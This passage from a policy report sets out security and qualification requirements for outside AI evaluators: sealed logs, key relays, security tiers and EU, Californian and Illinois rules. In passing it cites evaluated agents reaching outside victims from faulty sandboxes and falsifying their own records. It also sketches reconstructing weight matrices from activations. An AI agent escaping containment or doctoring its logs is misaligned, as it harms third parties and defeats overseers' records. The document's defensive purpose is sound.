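4. It compares the settings actually in force with those the developer agreed to, and blocks the run if they differ.

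The last step would have been the most useful in the Irregular case, where the two sides understood the setup differently. It works only if both sides have written down what they agreed. Someone other than the environment's builder should write the check, because a builder who wrongly thinks the internet is off may not think to test for internet access.

After an incident, the evaluator has to repeat these checks before it restarts. On 16 October, three American agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) published voluntary practices for such cases. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises them. The agencies also recommend confirming that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did.

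### Recording the configuration and telling those affected

Evaluators sometimes discover a fault months after a test and then need to know which earlier runs used the faulty setup. A columnist in SC Media proposes keeping a dated record of every run that includes the version of the environment, the network policy in effect, the targets, the model and its safeguards, whether clients shared the system, and where the evidence is. An evaluator could then list the affected runs in minutes, rather than having to search transcripts for signs of trouble as Anthropic did.

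The same columnist argues that contracts usually require notice only when something goes wrong in the client's own test. They should also require notice of faults in any system the client's test has used, even if the evaluator discovers the fault while working for somebody else. Irregular's clients needed such a clause because they depended on the same supplier. Anthropic identified its incidents on 24 July and told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. An evaluator can give this warning without revealing another client's secrets, because the client being warned needs to know only which of its own runs used the faulty setup, when they used it, and which control failed.

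The contract should also name who warns the outside victims. Otherwise, the evaluator and the developer may each assume the other has done it. Anthropic contacted the three organisations itself, three days after it identified the incidents, so a three-day limit seems achievable when the victim is identifiable. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop also called for stronger contract terms on notification.

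Public disclosure also needs a set date. Irregular wrote in August that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google didn't confirm its case until 18 September. Google told the Wall Street Journal that it hadn't considered disclosure necessary because the companies had suffered no harm. If an evaluator has to wait for its slowest client, it can't warn other evaluators who may be making the same mistake.

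### Keeping evidence without keeping every secret

All of this depends on logs being kept until somebody needs them. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive of the security vendor Mitiga, warns that organisations typically delete logs after 90 days. If Anthropic had done so, by 24 July it would have lost every run from before 25 April, possibly including the earliest of its three incidents, which dates from that month. It would also have lost the January run that it found in August. With zero data retention, Anthropic would have had no transcripts of its own to search.

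But transcripts contain secrets of the developer, the evaluator and the victims, and keeping them longer gives thieves more time to steal them. National Law Review notes that the agencies' advice to preserve evidence may conflict with duties to keep as little personal data as possible, and recommends that companies resolve the conflict before an incident.

The conflict eases if evaluators don't treat all records alike. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) describes a baseline for American federal agencies, which keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. An evaluator could keep two records of each run for a year: its configuration and a list of the outside addresses it contacted. These reveal far less than transcripts but would often be enough to show which runs need a closer look.

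The evaluator could keep the full transcripts for the same period, encrypting each run with a separate key. It would split each key into three shares, held by the evaluator, the developer and an outside auditor. Opening a transcript would take any two shares, so the developer couldn't block an investigation by refusing its share, and a thief who broke into the evaluator would get only unreadable files. At the end of the year, two of the three holders would destroy their shares, making every copy of the transcript unreadable, including forgotten backups. If an investigation was under way, they would wait.

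Sealing hides a log but doesn't prove that it is complete. For that, the evaluator can compute a fingerprint *h* of each entry together with the fingerprint before it, using a standard function *H* that gives a different result if even one character changes:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If the evaluator sends the newest fingerprint to the developer every day, neither side can later alter or delete an old entry without the other being able to detect it. The fingerprints are a few dozen bytes each and don't reveal what the entries contain. They can't show that an entry was true when it was written, though, and agents in the Hugging Face case falsified some of their own records. The logging system therefore has to be outside the sandbox, where the agent can't reach it.

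A sealed log also can't stop an attack in progress. The live monitor has to read everything as it happens, so the evaluator still has to trust whoever runs it. Victims never agreed to have their data stored for a year, so that data needs separate treatment. Once a victim has been told and received the evidence it needs, the evaluator could delete the stolen records and keep only a note of the type and amount of data they contained. This works only if the evaluator seals those records separately from the rest of the transcript, so that it can destroy their key without losing the other evidence.

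## Security controls asked of evaluators

Sealed logs and a tested sandbox help little if attackers can easily break into an evaluator's accounts and laptops. Developers therefore ask evaluators for security controls, which are measures that prevent a leak or limit its damage. Hurel and colleagues group controls as technical, procedural or contractual and match each control to a leak. The table lists some of them.

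| Kind | Control | Leak it should stop | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Least privilege: an account can do only what the test requires | Stolen credentials | Developer |
| Technical | Hardware security keys | Stolen credentials | Developer |
| Technical | Credentials that expire automatically | Access that outlasts the test | Developer |
| Technical | No-export environment: evaluators can use the model but can't take files out | Model theft | Developer |
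| Procedural | Screening of staff | Model theft | Both |
| Procedural | Logging and review of sessions | Model theft | Both |
| Procedural | Review of query patterns | Capability reconstruction | Developer |
| Procedural | Offboarding: closing accounts when someone leaves or a project ends | Access that outlasts the test | Both |
| Contractual | Destruction of data | Model theft | Both |
| Contractual | Notice of a breach | Stolen credentials | Both |
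| Contractual | Security check before access | Stolen credentials | Both |

The study assigns all the technical controls to developers and no controls to evaluators alone. This makes sense for the developer's own servers, but evaluators need technical controls of their own because a developer can't secure a cloud server that an evaluator's researcher has rented. METR lost an API key on such a server.

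The study's list also has no entry for model manipulation, although it describes write access as the riskiest kind. The study does recommend sandboxed fine-tuning to defend against jailbreaks, and this would also help against model manipulation.

### How technical controls fail

Giving evaluators only the access they need, known as least privilege, limits what a thief can do with a stolen account. But evaluators often discover what they need only after a test turns up something odd. If each new request takes a week, they will ask for too much at the start or abandon the lead. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers grant further requests for information unless they have a specific reason to refuse, which they should share with the evaluator. Least privilege can work under this rule if developers answer quickly.

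A hardware security key is a small device that a person plugs in or taps to log in. It responds only to the website its owner registered it with, so a fake login page gets nothing useful. It doesn't protect API keys, because programs use those with nobody present.

Expiry dates limit how long a stolen key works. They help against someone who has copied a key and no longer has access to the machine, but much less against an intruder who still does. The thief in the METR incident, for example, could have asked the agent for each new key.

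In a no-export environment, people can still photograph a screen or remember what was on it. The evaluator also has to export some results, and whoever checks them beforehand sees its findings and perhaps its tasks.

### How procedures and contracts fail

Screening may reveal that an applicant has a criminal record or a financial tie to a rival. It does little to prevent mistakes, which caused both of METR's leaks. It can also cause a small evaluator to lose a specialist it can't replace. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that export controls may restrict what foreign nationals can see, so one employee of a five-person firm could lose access despite doing nothing wrong.

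Session review works only if someone reads the logs. A reviewer from the developer would see the evaluator's tasks, while one from the evaluator might be too lenient with a colleague. One solution is for the evaluator to review the content while the developer monitors only the number and timing of requests.

Offboarding fails when nobody knows which accounts to close. If five people share one API key, the firm can't cut off the person who is leaving without interrupting the other four, and nobody can tell from the logs which of them sent a request. Giving each person a separate key solves both problems.

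Contractual controls depend heavily on the evaluator's honesty and alertness. Developers can't verify that an evaluator has destroyed every copy of their data, and a duty to report a breach within 24 hours doesn't help until the evaluator notices the breach. Hurel and colleagues also suggest banning "distillation-style" data logging during a test. This could conflict with evaluators' need to record transcripts as evidence. A contract could allow the recording but restrict who may use it and for what.

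Brundage and colleagues propose that evaluators be liable for breaches and face professional sanctions. Liability would make evaluators more careful but would rarely compensate the developer. Bucknall and colleagues put the cost of training the most advanced models at tens of millions of dollars, more than a five-person firm could repay. Such a firm probably has more to fear from losing access to every developer's models than from liability.

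### ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2

A developer that doesn't want to inspect every evaluator may ask for a certificate or an auditor's report. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An organisation chooses which part of its work the certificate will cover, assesses the risks there, selects controls, and justifies omitting any control on the standard's list. An outside body checks that this system is in place and that people follow it. The certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter audits in between.

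SOC 2 is an American type of report written by an accounting firm. It always covers security and can also cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type I report assesses the design of an organisation's controls on one date. A Type II report also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months, and lists the failures the auditor found, so a developer should read the report and not just check that the evaluator has one.

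Both are useful evidence that an evaluator does routine things reliably, such as closing the accounts of people who leave. This matters because routine failures cause many leaks. But a certificate may cover a firm's email and office laptops but not the cloud account where the firm runs AI agents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* tell auditors to verify that independent assessments cover the model's lifecycle and infrastructure. Developers can similarly ask evaluators whether the certificate covers the sandbox and the systems that hold the developer's keys and transcripts.

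Timing is another limitation. Brundage and colleagues note that certified organisations must maintain their controls continuously and correct weaknesses as conditions change. But auditors visit only occasionally, and an evaluator may build a new test environment the week after they leave. A new firm, however careful, also can't produce a six-month Type II report until it has operated for six months.

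Neither document shows that a sandbox can contain a capable agent, or that employees won't accidentally disclose information to a rival developer. Neither specifies how strong an attacker the evaluator could withstand.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by Sella Nevo and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels for organisations that hold a model's weights, ranked by the attacker each level is meant to stop. The examples in the last column illustrate what each attacker might try against an evaluator.

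| Level | Attacker the organisation can probably stop | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Trying passwords from an old leak |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic attempt | Phishing the staff, or using a known flaw that nobody has patched |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Bribing an employee to copy files |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies | Spending months breaking into the evaluator's software supplier |
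| SL5 | The top priorities of the best such agencies | Combining several unknown flaws with a planted employee |

An ISO certificate concerns how an organisation manages its security, while a RAND level is a claim about whether an attack would succeed. The RAND level is closer to what a developer wants to know, but it is much harder to prove, because an organisation that has never detected a state hacking agency on its network may have failed to notice an intrusion.

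The levels apply to weights, which most evaluators don't hold, so SL4 doesn't fit a firm that has only an API key. The ranking of attackers is still useful for protecting other secrets. A firm with a key to an unreleased model without safeguards should expect criminals to want it, while a firm testing a public model may need to worry mainly about people who steal computing credit. A firm of five has little hope of defending itself alone if the likely attacker is a state agency.

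### Should an evaluator protect an asset as well as its owner does?

It seems fair that anyone who receives a secret should protect it at least as well as its owner does. For copied weights this follows from how theft works, because the thief needs only one copy and will go after the one that is easiest to steal. Suppose the developer has a 1% chance of losing the weights in a given year, and an evaluator with a copy has a 10% chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is:

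1 − 0.99 × 0.90 ≈ 10.9%

The developer's expensive security now makes little difference. If the evaluator reduces its own risk to 1%, the total falls to:

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 2%

This is still twice the original risk, even though the evaluator protects the weights as well as the developer does. With five such evaluators, it would be almost 6%. Equal protection is therefore only a minimum for copied weights, and it is safer not to make the copy. Trask and colleagues argue that even evaluators who need access to the weights can test a model without the weights being transferred to them.

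The rule is excessive for queries to a public model. Someone who steals an evaluator's ordinary API key gains only the access any customer can buy, though the evaluator is billed for it. Guarding the key as strictly as model weights would not keep the thief from using the model, because the thief could open an account instead. The evaluator's own tasks may still need protection, and the key becomes more sensitive if the developer has switched off safety filters for that account.

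An evaluator should protect its access to an unreleased model as well as the developer protects the same access for its own employees, even if the developer guards other kinds of access to the model more strictly. If hundreds of employees query the model from ordinary company laptops, the developer can't reasonably require an evaluator to work from a guarded room. But if the developer is careless with a model that could help someone make a weapon, the evaluator should be more careful than the developer, because a leak would harm people outside both organisations.

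The rule should also apply to developers when they receive an evaluator's tasks. AISI lets only named staff see its tasks, so a developer that stores them in a log open to whole engineering teams protects them less well than AISI does.

### What each side asks for

Developers' published requirements are much vaguer than the RUSI list. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes practices at the frontier model developers that belong to the forum. It says evaluators must demonstrate "security readiness" before they receive privileged access, meaning that they follow strict rules for handling data, honour confidentiality agreements and control who has access. They should get only the minimum information necessary and provide sufficient security guarantees, particularly if the developer gives them a model with fewer safeguards than the public version. The forum acknowledges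 that prescribed standards don't yet exist, so each developer decides what counts as sufficient.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. One requires them to take "all actions reasonably necessary" to protect confidential information, including procedures that minimise unauthorised use. The excerpts don't name a certificate or any specific technical control. This lets small evaluators choose measures that suit them, but they can't be sure in advance that they have done enough, because after a leak almost any precaution they didn't take can look reasonably necessary.

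The excerpts define confidential information broadly enough to include the outputs of unreleased models, the work the evaluator produces for OpenAI, and the terms of the contract. An evaluator's own notes and charts may therefore need the same protection as documents from OpenAI. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential as long as they remain trade secrets. An evaluator has to label what it receives, or it won't know years later which files it may release.

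In return, evaluators want developers to protect their tasks. OpenAI says it has provided zero data retention "where needed". Brundage and colleagues go further and recommend test environments in which the developer can't observe or influence the tests. They also suggest giving evaluators secured devices that the developer can monitor. The two recommendations can conflict, because a developer monitoring the device might see the tasks on the screen. Before opening a held-out task on such a device, an evaluator should agree in writing with the developer on what the monitoring records.

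Bucknall and colleagues add that evaluators may need to hide their methods and metrics as well as their tasks. Evaluators also need to know which version of a model they tested, since a developer could otherwise release a different one. A developer worried that a version name would reveal something about the model could use an arbitrary identifier instead.

Hurel and colleagues also suggest protecting evaluators from legal claims over good-faith research. Without this protection, an evaluator could hesitate to report a leak it caused by mistake, and the developer would learn of it later than it should.

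### A five-person firm with access to an unreleased model

Suppose a firm of five is testing an unreleased, helpful-only model through an API for three weeks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists helpful-only access among the forms OpenAI gave outside testers of GPT-5, and puts their longest continuous access at no more than three weeks. The firm holds API keys, transcripts, its own tasks, and the knowledge that the model exists. A reasonable list of controls would be:

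1. Only the three people doing the test get access. Each has a separate key that works for one model, only from the firm's network, and expires on day 21.
2. They use encrypted laptops reserved for the project, and hardware security keys for every account that leads to an API key or a transcript.
3. A small relay server stores the API keys and adds them to outgoing requests, so agents and scripts never hold one. The relay records who sent each request.
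4. All transcripts go into one encrypted store. Nobody pastes them into another company's chatbot or coding assistant.
5. A colleague who isn't running the test compares each day's use with the planned runs.
6. Two people at the firm and one at the developer can revoke the keys at any hour. The firm reports a suspected theft within 24 hours, without waiting until it is certain.
7. On the last day the firm checks that the keys no longer work, deletes its working copies and seals the records it has agreed to keep.

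The relay should also limit spending. If the firm plans to use $2,000 a day and sets the limit at $2,500, a thief can spend at most $500 a day without interrupting the firm's own runs, or $10,500 over 21 days. The limit prevents a loss like METR's, but a few dollars' worth of answers from a helpful-only model could still be dangerous. The relay and the network restriction therefore matter more than the spending limit.

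The developer should provide zero data retention, an identifier for the model version, and a written list of what it considers confidential. The developer doesn't need an ISO certificate to judge the evaluator's controls. It could learn more about this engagement by having an outside specialist spend a few days attacking the relay and the staff's accounts than from a certificate for the firm's office.

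### If the firm also receives activations

Bucknall and colleagues note that developers have reason to keep activations private if someone could use them to reconstruct the model. Whether that is possible depends on which activations the firm receives. Much of a language model consists of matrices, tables of weights that turn a list of inputs *x* into a list of outputs *y*:

y = Wx

Take a matrix *W* with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs. Somebody who has both lists for 10,000 sufficiently different tokens can arrange them as the columns of two tables, *X* and *Y*, and solve for the weights:

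W = YX⁻¹

The data needed would be:

10,000 tokens × 20,000 numbers × 2 bytes = 400 MB

Under an egress cap of 1 GB a day, a thief could take the inputs and outputs needed to calculate one matrix of 100 million weights in less than half a day. Rounding would make the copy inexact and increase the number of tokens needed. A model with a trillion weights contains as many as 10,000 such matrices, so copying them all this way would require taking about 4 TB of data, which would take 4,000 days. The cap therefore protects the model as a whole but not individual parts of it. The calculation requires both the inputs and the outputs of the same matrix. Activations taken only between layers don't permit it directly, because each layer performs several other operations as well.

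The firm and the developer would add these controls to the earlier list:

- The developer supplies activations only from agreed layers, never both sides of the same matrix, and limits the number of tokens.
- The firm analyses the activations in an environment without internet access, preferably one the developer already secures, and takes out only results.
- Two people approve each export. One is a specialist from the firm who can recognise raw activations in a file, and the other is someone the developer accepts.
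- The developer screens everyone who handles activations. Any cooling-off period applies to those people and not to the whole firm.
- The firm destroys the raw activations at the end but keeps its prompts and code. If the developer preserves the model version, they can regenerate the activations to settle a dispute.

These additions are hard on a small firm. If only two of its five staff understand activations, one has to check the other's exports, and the work stops when either is ill.

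Working on the developer's premises would leave the firm with fewer computers of its own to secure. It doesn't require a large team. In March 2026 a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues say that on-site work allows stronger physical security but that evaluators are likely to come across more secrets, some by accident. They suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work and limiting what they can take off the premises. The firm would have to accept these added restrictions on its staff and do its most sensitive work on the developer's computers. If it wants to keep its methods private from the developer, it needs a secured environment that somebody else runs.

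## Qualifications matched to what an evaluator handles

A five-person firm that works for three developers may have to prove its security three times, because each developer sets its own requirements. One approval that all three accept would save a lot of work, but a single standard would be hard to set. A standard strict enough for firms that hold model weights would exclude firms that only send prompts, and no developer would hand over weights on the basis of a standard low enough for those firms to meet.

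A security-scoped competence requirement avoids this problem because each approval covers only specified material. To get approval, an evaluator must prove it has the security skills and controls needed for the most sensitive material it will handle. A firm could be approved to run black-box tests of unreleased models but not to handle model weights.

### What an evaluator would have to prove

A useful scope specifies the material, the form of access and the systems involved. For example, a firm might be approved to query unreleased models through the relay server that an inspector tested in March, and to store the transcripts, but not to receive activations, weights or documents about training. If the firm builds a new relay, the approval doesn't cover it until someone has tested it.

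The access levels AL1 to AL3 can't define the scope on their own, because they describe only access to the model, not the other secrets an evaluator holds. A firm that only sends prompts may have written hazardous biology tasks. An investigator who never queries the model may hold victims' records and details of unfixed flaws. An auditor who only reads documents may learn how the developer protects its weights, which could help someone steal them. The scope therefore needs separate entries for hazardous tasks, incident data and confidential documents.

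The proof would cover people, procedures and systems. For people, the firm names everyone who will have access, shows that it has checked them, and shows that someone on the team can recognise sensitive material before it leaves. For procedures, a demonstration is better than a written policy. For instance, the inspector can time how long the firm takes to revoke a key on request. For systems, outside specialists attack the actual relay, sandbox or transcript store that the firm will use.

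Developers already expect such proof before they give access, but according to the Frontier Model Forum, few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. An independent approver could examine each evaluator once and tell every developer the evaluator's scope, without sharing details of its defences. The approver would repeat the examination about once a year, or sooner if the evaluator changes its systems, loses a key employee or has a breach.

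### The European rules

The EU's Code of Practice gives developers of the most capable general-purpose models a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, requires developers to have "adequately qualified" independent evaluators test such models, with two exceptions (Appendix 3.5). To qualify, an evaluator must have expertise in the risk, experience testing models, and "appropriate internal and external information security protocols", and must agree to protect any commercially confidential information it needs to see.

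Appendix 3.5 doesn't define "appropriate", so the developer decides what it means. Under Measure 7.4, the developer must explain its choice of evaluator to the EU's AI Office in a report on the model. The AI Office can question the choice, but by then the evaluator has usually finished its tests.

Parts of the Code already match security to access. Under Appendix 4.4, developers run background checks on employees and contractors who have or might reasonably obtain access to unreleased weights, and the duty to give evaluators access doesn't override this. For models already on the market, Measure 3.5 requires developers to give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable version, to its chains of thought, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators, and the criteria and security measures may differ between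 the three kinds of access. This is close to a scoped requirement, but each developer writes its own requirements.

The Code also bars developers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of an outside evaluator's pre-release tests without permission. After release, they can't retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they can normally delay publication of a finding by no more than 30 business days.

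One exception to Appendix 3.5 covers models that are similar to, or safer than, one already assessed. The other applies if the developer searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the model's risks, and justify in its report the lack of an outside test.

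This second exception gives developers a bad incentive, because demanding more security makes their search more likely to fail. An evaluator can't produce a six-month SOC 2 report for a call that closes after four weeks. A public register of evaluators and their approved scopes would make it much harder for a developer to claim that no suitable evaluator exists. Small developers can ask the AI Office for help with Appendix 3.5, but the appendix doesn't offer similar help to small evaluators.

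The AI Act itself has more formal rules for notified bodies, organisations that a member state designates to check certain high-risk AI systems, including some biometric ones. These bodies don't evaluate general-purpose models like those METR tests, but their rules are a useful comparison. Under Article 31 they must be independent, competent and insured, meet "suitable cybersecurity requirements", and bind their staff to professional secrecy. An applicant must state which types of AI system it wants to assess, so its designation is limited to certain types. Under the 2024 text of the Act, a body can start work if nobody objects within two weeks of the notification, or within two months if it has no accreditation certificate.

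Annex VII of the Act lets a notified body see a model's parameters only if other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. However, Article 31 sets no higher security standard for a body that receives the parameters.

### California and Illinois

California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. From 1 January 2029, the first bans anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state (final text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with Californian law. A review of whether a developer follows its published safety framework might count, but a test of a model's biology skills probably wouldn't.

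To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, any certifications, a description of its services and its standard procedures. The state doesn't examine the auditor before registering it, and the state's website must explain that registration isn't an endorsement. Registered auditors must assign staff who together have the necessary expertise. They can't audit their own work or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was materially responsible at the client for the subject of the audit.

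AB 1405 has no clause on information security and no general duty of confidentiality. An earlier draft, archived in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), limited when auditors could disclose a client's confidential information. It also required each auditor to list the types of AI system it was registering to audit, which could have become the basis for scopes. Neither provision is in the final law.

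The omission matters more because auditors must keep the evidence for their results for at least ten years. Suppose an auditor has a 3% chance of a serious breach each year. The chance of at least one breach in ten years is:

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%

Many secrets lose value in that time, but a training method or a hazardous task may not. Auditors also have 90 days to update their published information after a material change. That delay may be fine for a change of address, but a firm could complete four three-week tests on a new, unexamined system within those 90 days.

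The state can still add a security rule, because AB 1405 lets the agency in charge adopt further standards of competence and professional conduct. But licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules count as meeting this part of the law, so a security standard adopted under it might not bind them. Their profession's rules do require them to keep clients' information confidential.

The second law, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), lets the state designate some auditors as independent verification organisations. The agency must publish application requirements and criteria by 1 January 2028. At a minimum, it must consider whether an applicant can assess risks, has expert staff, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. Security isn't on this list, but "lapses in cybersecurity" are among the reasons the agency must consider for suspending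 or ending a designation. An organisation could therefore lose its designation over a security weakness that the agency wasn't required to check for during the application.

The agency could correct this by adding security to the entry criteria, since the list is only a minimum. SB 813 also requires the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable, so it could accept an ISO certificate as part of the proof. But no developer has to hire a designated organisation, and a release from the California State Senate describes the framework as voluntary.

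Under Illinois's SB 315, frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says includes technical expertise in frontier AI safety. Audits must also be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

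Such standards can require an auditor to keep a client's secrets, but an auditor can follow them and still have a badly secured server. Developers in Illinois may also have to choose auditors before any state has designated one, because California's criteria for verification organisations are not due until the day the Illinois audits begin.

| Rule | Who decides whether the evaluator qualifies | Security | Confidentiality |
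|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Appendix 3.5 | The developer, which explains its choice to the AI Office | "Appropriate" protocols, not defined | An agreement to protect commercial secrets the evaluator needs |
| EU AI Act, Article 31 (notified bodies) | A national authority | "Suitable" requirements, not defined | Professional secrecy |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody before registration; the state can remove an auditor later | No clause | No general duty; accountants have their own rules |
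| California SB 813 | A state agency | Lapses can lead to suspension; not a minimum entry criterion | No duty towards clients; the organisation may redact its own annual report |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer hires the auditor; the attorney general enforces the law | General auditing standards and best practices | General auditing standards and best practices |

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators, has also published a standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside assessments. These conditions mostly protect the evaluator's freedom to do its work, so a developer worried about leaks would want separate proof of security.

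### How other fields examine their examiners

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. A national accreditation body visits a laboratory, watches its staff work, and publishes a list of the tests the laboratory has shown it can do. Accreditation for measuring lead in drinking water doesn't cover lead in soil. The accreditation body has to reassess the laboratory at least every five years, with visits in between. Laboratories must also make legally enforceable commitments to keep clients' information confidential, but the standard doesn't specify how strong an attacker they should withstand.

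Accredited laboratories also take proficiency tests, in which they analyse samples whose contents the organiser already knows. An approver could test an AI evaluator's security in a similar way. It could plant a harmless key in the evaluator's systems, use the key as a thief would, and see whether anyone notices. An evaluator that notices only half of such thefts would catch all of five independent ones with a probability of:

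0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

Five tests of this kind would cost little and would reveal the weakness that let a thief use METR's credits for three weeks.

Under Common Criteria, a scheme for testing the security of IT products, the manufacturer chooses and pays an approved laboratory to test its product, but a separate certification body oversees the work and decides whether to issue a certificate. The EU's version also limits what each laboratory may test. A laboratory that wants to test products at the "high" assurance level needs authorisation from a national authority as well as accreditation, because it has to imitate skilled and well-funded attackers.

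The closest precedent is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the US defence department's scheme for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information. At Level 2, contractors must meet 110 security requirements, and every three years private firms assess most of the contractors that need an outside certificate. Before a firm can assess anyone, a government team assesses the firm's systems against Level 2, because the firm will see its clients' sensitive information. The firm's assessors also undergo background investigations. At Level 3, the government team assesses the contractors itself.

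AI evaluators are in much the same position as these assessment firms, and developers have the same interest as contractors. An approver could divide the work as CMMC does, with private inspectors for most scopes and a government body for evaluators that want to hold model weights.

CMMC also shows how a requirement can create more demand for assessments than assessors can meet. The defence department estimated that more than 76,000 organisations would need an outside Level 2 assessment, or about 25,500 a year over a three-year cycle. Even with 100 assessment firms, each would have to complete about 255 a year, or one every working day. Far fewer AI evaluators would need assessment, but few people could assess them.

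### A possible set of tiers

No current law sets security tiers for AI evaluators. The tiers below are this report's own and combine the access levels from Charnock and colleagues with common security controls, the Code's rules for protecting weights, and CMMC's practice of examining the assessors.

| Scope | People | Procedures | Systems | Check and renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, public model with normal safeguards | One person responsible for security | Report stolen keys | Separate keys; encrypted laptops | Signed declaration, yearly |
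| AL1, unreleased or helpful-only model | Identity and conflict checks for named users | Demonstrate key revocation and deletion of data | Key relay; encrypted transcripts; tested sandbox if agents run | Outsiders attack these systems, yearly |
| AL2, fine-tuning and log-probabilities | Add a specialist who can tell what the outputs reveal about the model | Record and delete every fine-tuned copy; review exports | Fine-tuned copies stay with the developer; query limits | Add one supervised trial test |
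| AL3, internals without a copy of the weights | Background checks; two people able to judge exports | Two approvals per export; rules on work for rivals | Secured environment without internet access | Inspect the environment before first use, then yearly |
| AL3, with a copy of the weights | Background checks for everyone who could reach the copy, including administrators | Register every copy; review access every six months | Encryption, secure enclaves, guarded premises | Government-led attack test before the transfer, then yearly |

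The AL3 row is split because evaluators can do much white-box work without a copy of the weights. The requirements for holding a copy come largely from the Code, which requires developers to keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights of an unreleased model. The developer would have to register any copy an evaluator holds and would remain responsible for it.

Hazardous tasks or incident data can move an evaluator to stricter controls even if its access to the model stays at AL1. For instance, a firm that stores instructions for repeating a break-in should have outside testers try to break into its transcript store, whichever model it tests. An evaluator that works entirely on the developer's premises can skip most of the systems column, because the developer runs the systems, but it still has to prove that its people and procedures are sound. The same would be true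 in a secured environment that several evaluators share.

Brundage and colleagues propose a related scheme in which auditors earn tiered certifications with endorsements for specialities. They also define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies, not which secrets the auditor may hold. Reaching a higher level requires deeper access, so an auditor with a narrow security scope can't offer the most reliable conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia when one lacks the necessary expertise. The same approach could work for security, with a small biology firm writing the tasks and a partner with a wider security scope running them.

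### Who would be shut out and who would choose

Any approval scheme favours large organisations, since its costs don't shrink much with the size of the applicant. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the state agency expected an earlier version of the auditor register to cost between $5 million and $10 million a year. The final law lets the agency set fees up to its reasonable costs. If 50 auditors registered and their fees had to cover the lower figure, each would pay:

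$5 million ÷ 50 = $100,000 a year

An accounting firm could afford this easily, but a nonprofit with five employees might have to dismiss one of them. With 500 auditors, the fee would fall to $10,000. The state could also charge less than its costs and pay the rest from taxes. The register doesn't involve an examination, so a scheme that tests each applicant's systems by attacking them would cost more, and it would need outside money if small evaluators are to take part.

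Scopes reduce this burden because most evaluators don't need the expensive tiers. They also shorten the wait for approval. Suppose an approver has two inspection teams, each of which takes six weeks per evaluator, so together they can inspect about 17 a year. If all 50 applicants needed a full inspection, the last would wait about three years. If 35 of them tested only public models and could sign a declaration instead, the teams would finish the other 15 in about 11 months.

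Critics who study public models on their own initiative should not need approval. They hold none of the developer's secrets, and requiring a licence would give companies or governments a way to silence them. AB 1405 mostly avoids this danger because it defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party.

NetChoice (2026), a trade association for technology companies, raised a different objection when it opposed SB 315 in May. It argued that frontier safety audits have no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods, yet developers could face penalties of up to $3 million. This is a fair criticism of the timetable, but few auditors will pay for certification before anyone requires it, so the same argument would justify waiting forever. CMMC compromises by letting new assessment firms start work once they have passed the security assessment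 and obtained authorisation, then giving them 27 months to meet the international standard for inspection bodies. An AI approver could likewise grant provisional approval for narrow scopes first, without relaxing the security checks.

Critical evaluators are at greater risk when the developer can reject them. Under both the EU Code and SB 315, the developer chooses who examines it. It can call a critical evaluator's security inadequate, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that is true. If an independent approver has cleared the evaluator for the relevant scope, the developer can't make this claim without evidence. It should have to report any new evidence to the approver, which would then investigate and could suspend the evaluator. A deadline of ten business days would stop the developer from using the investigation to delay a test until after release.

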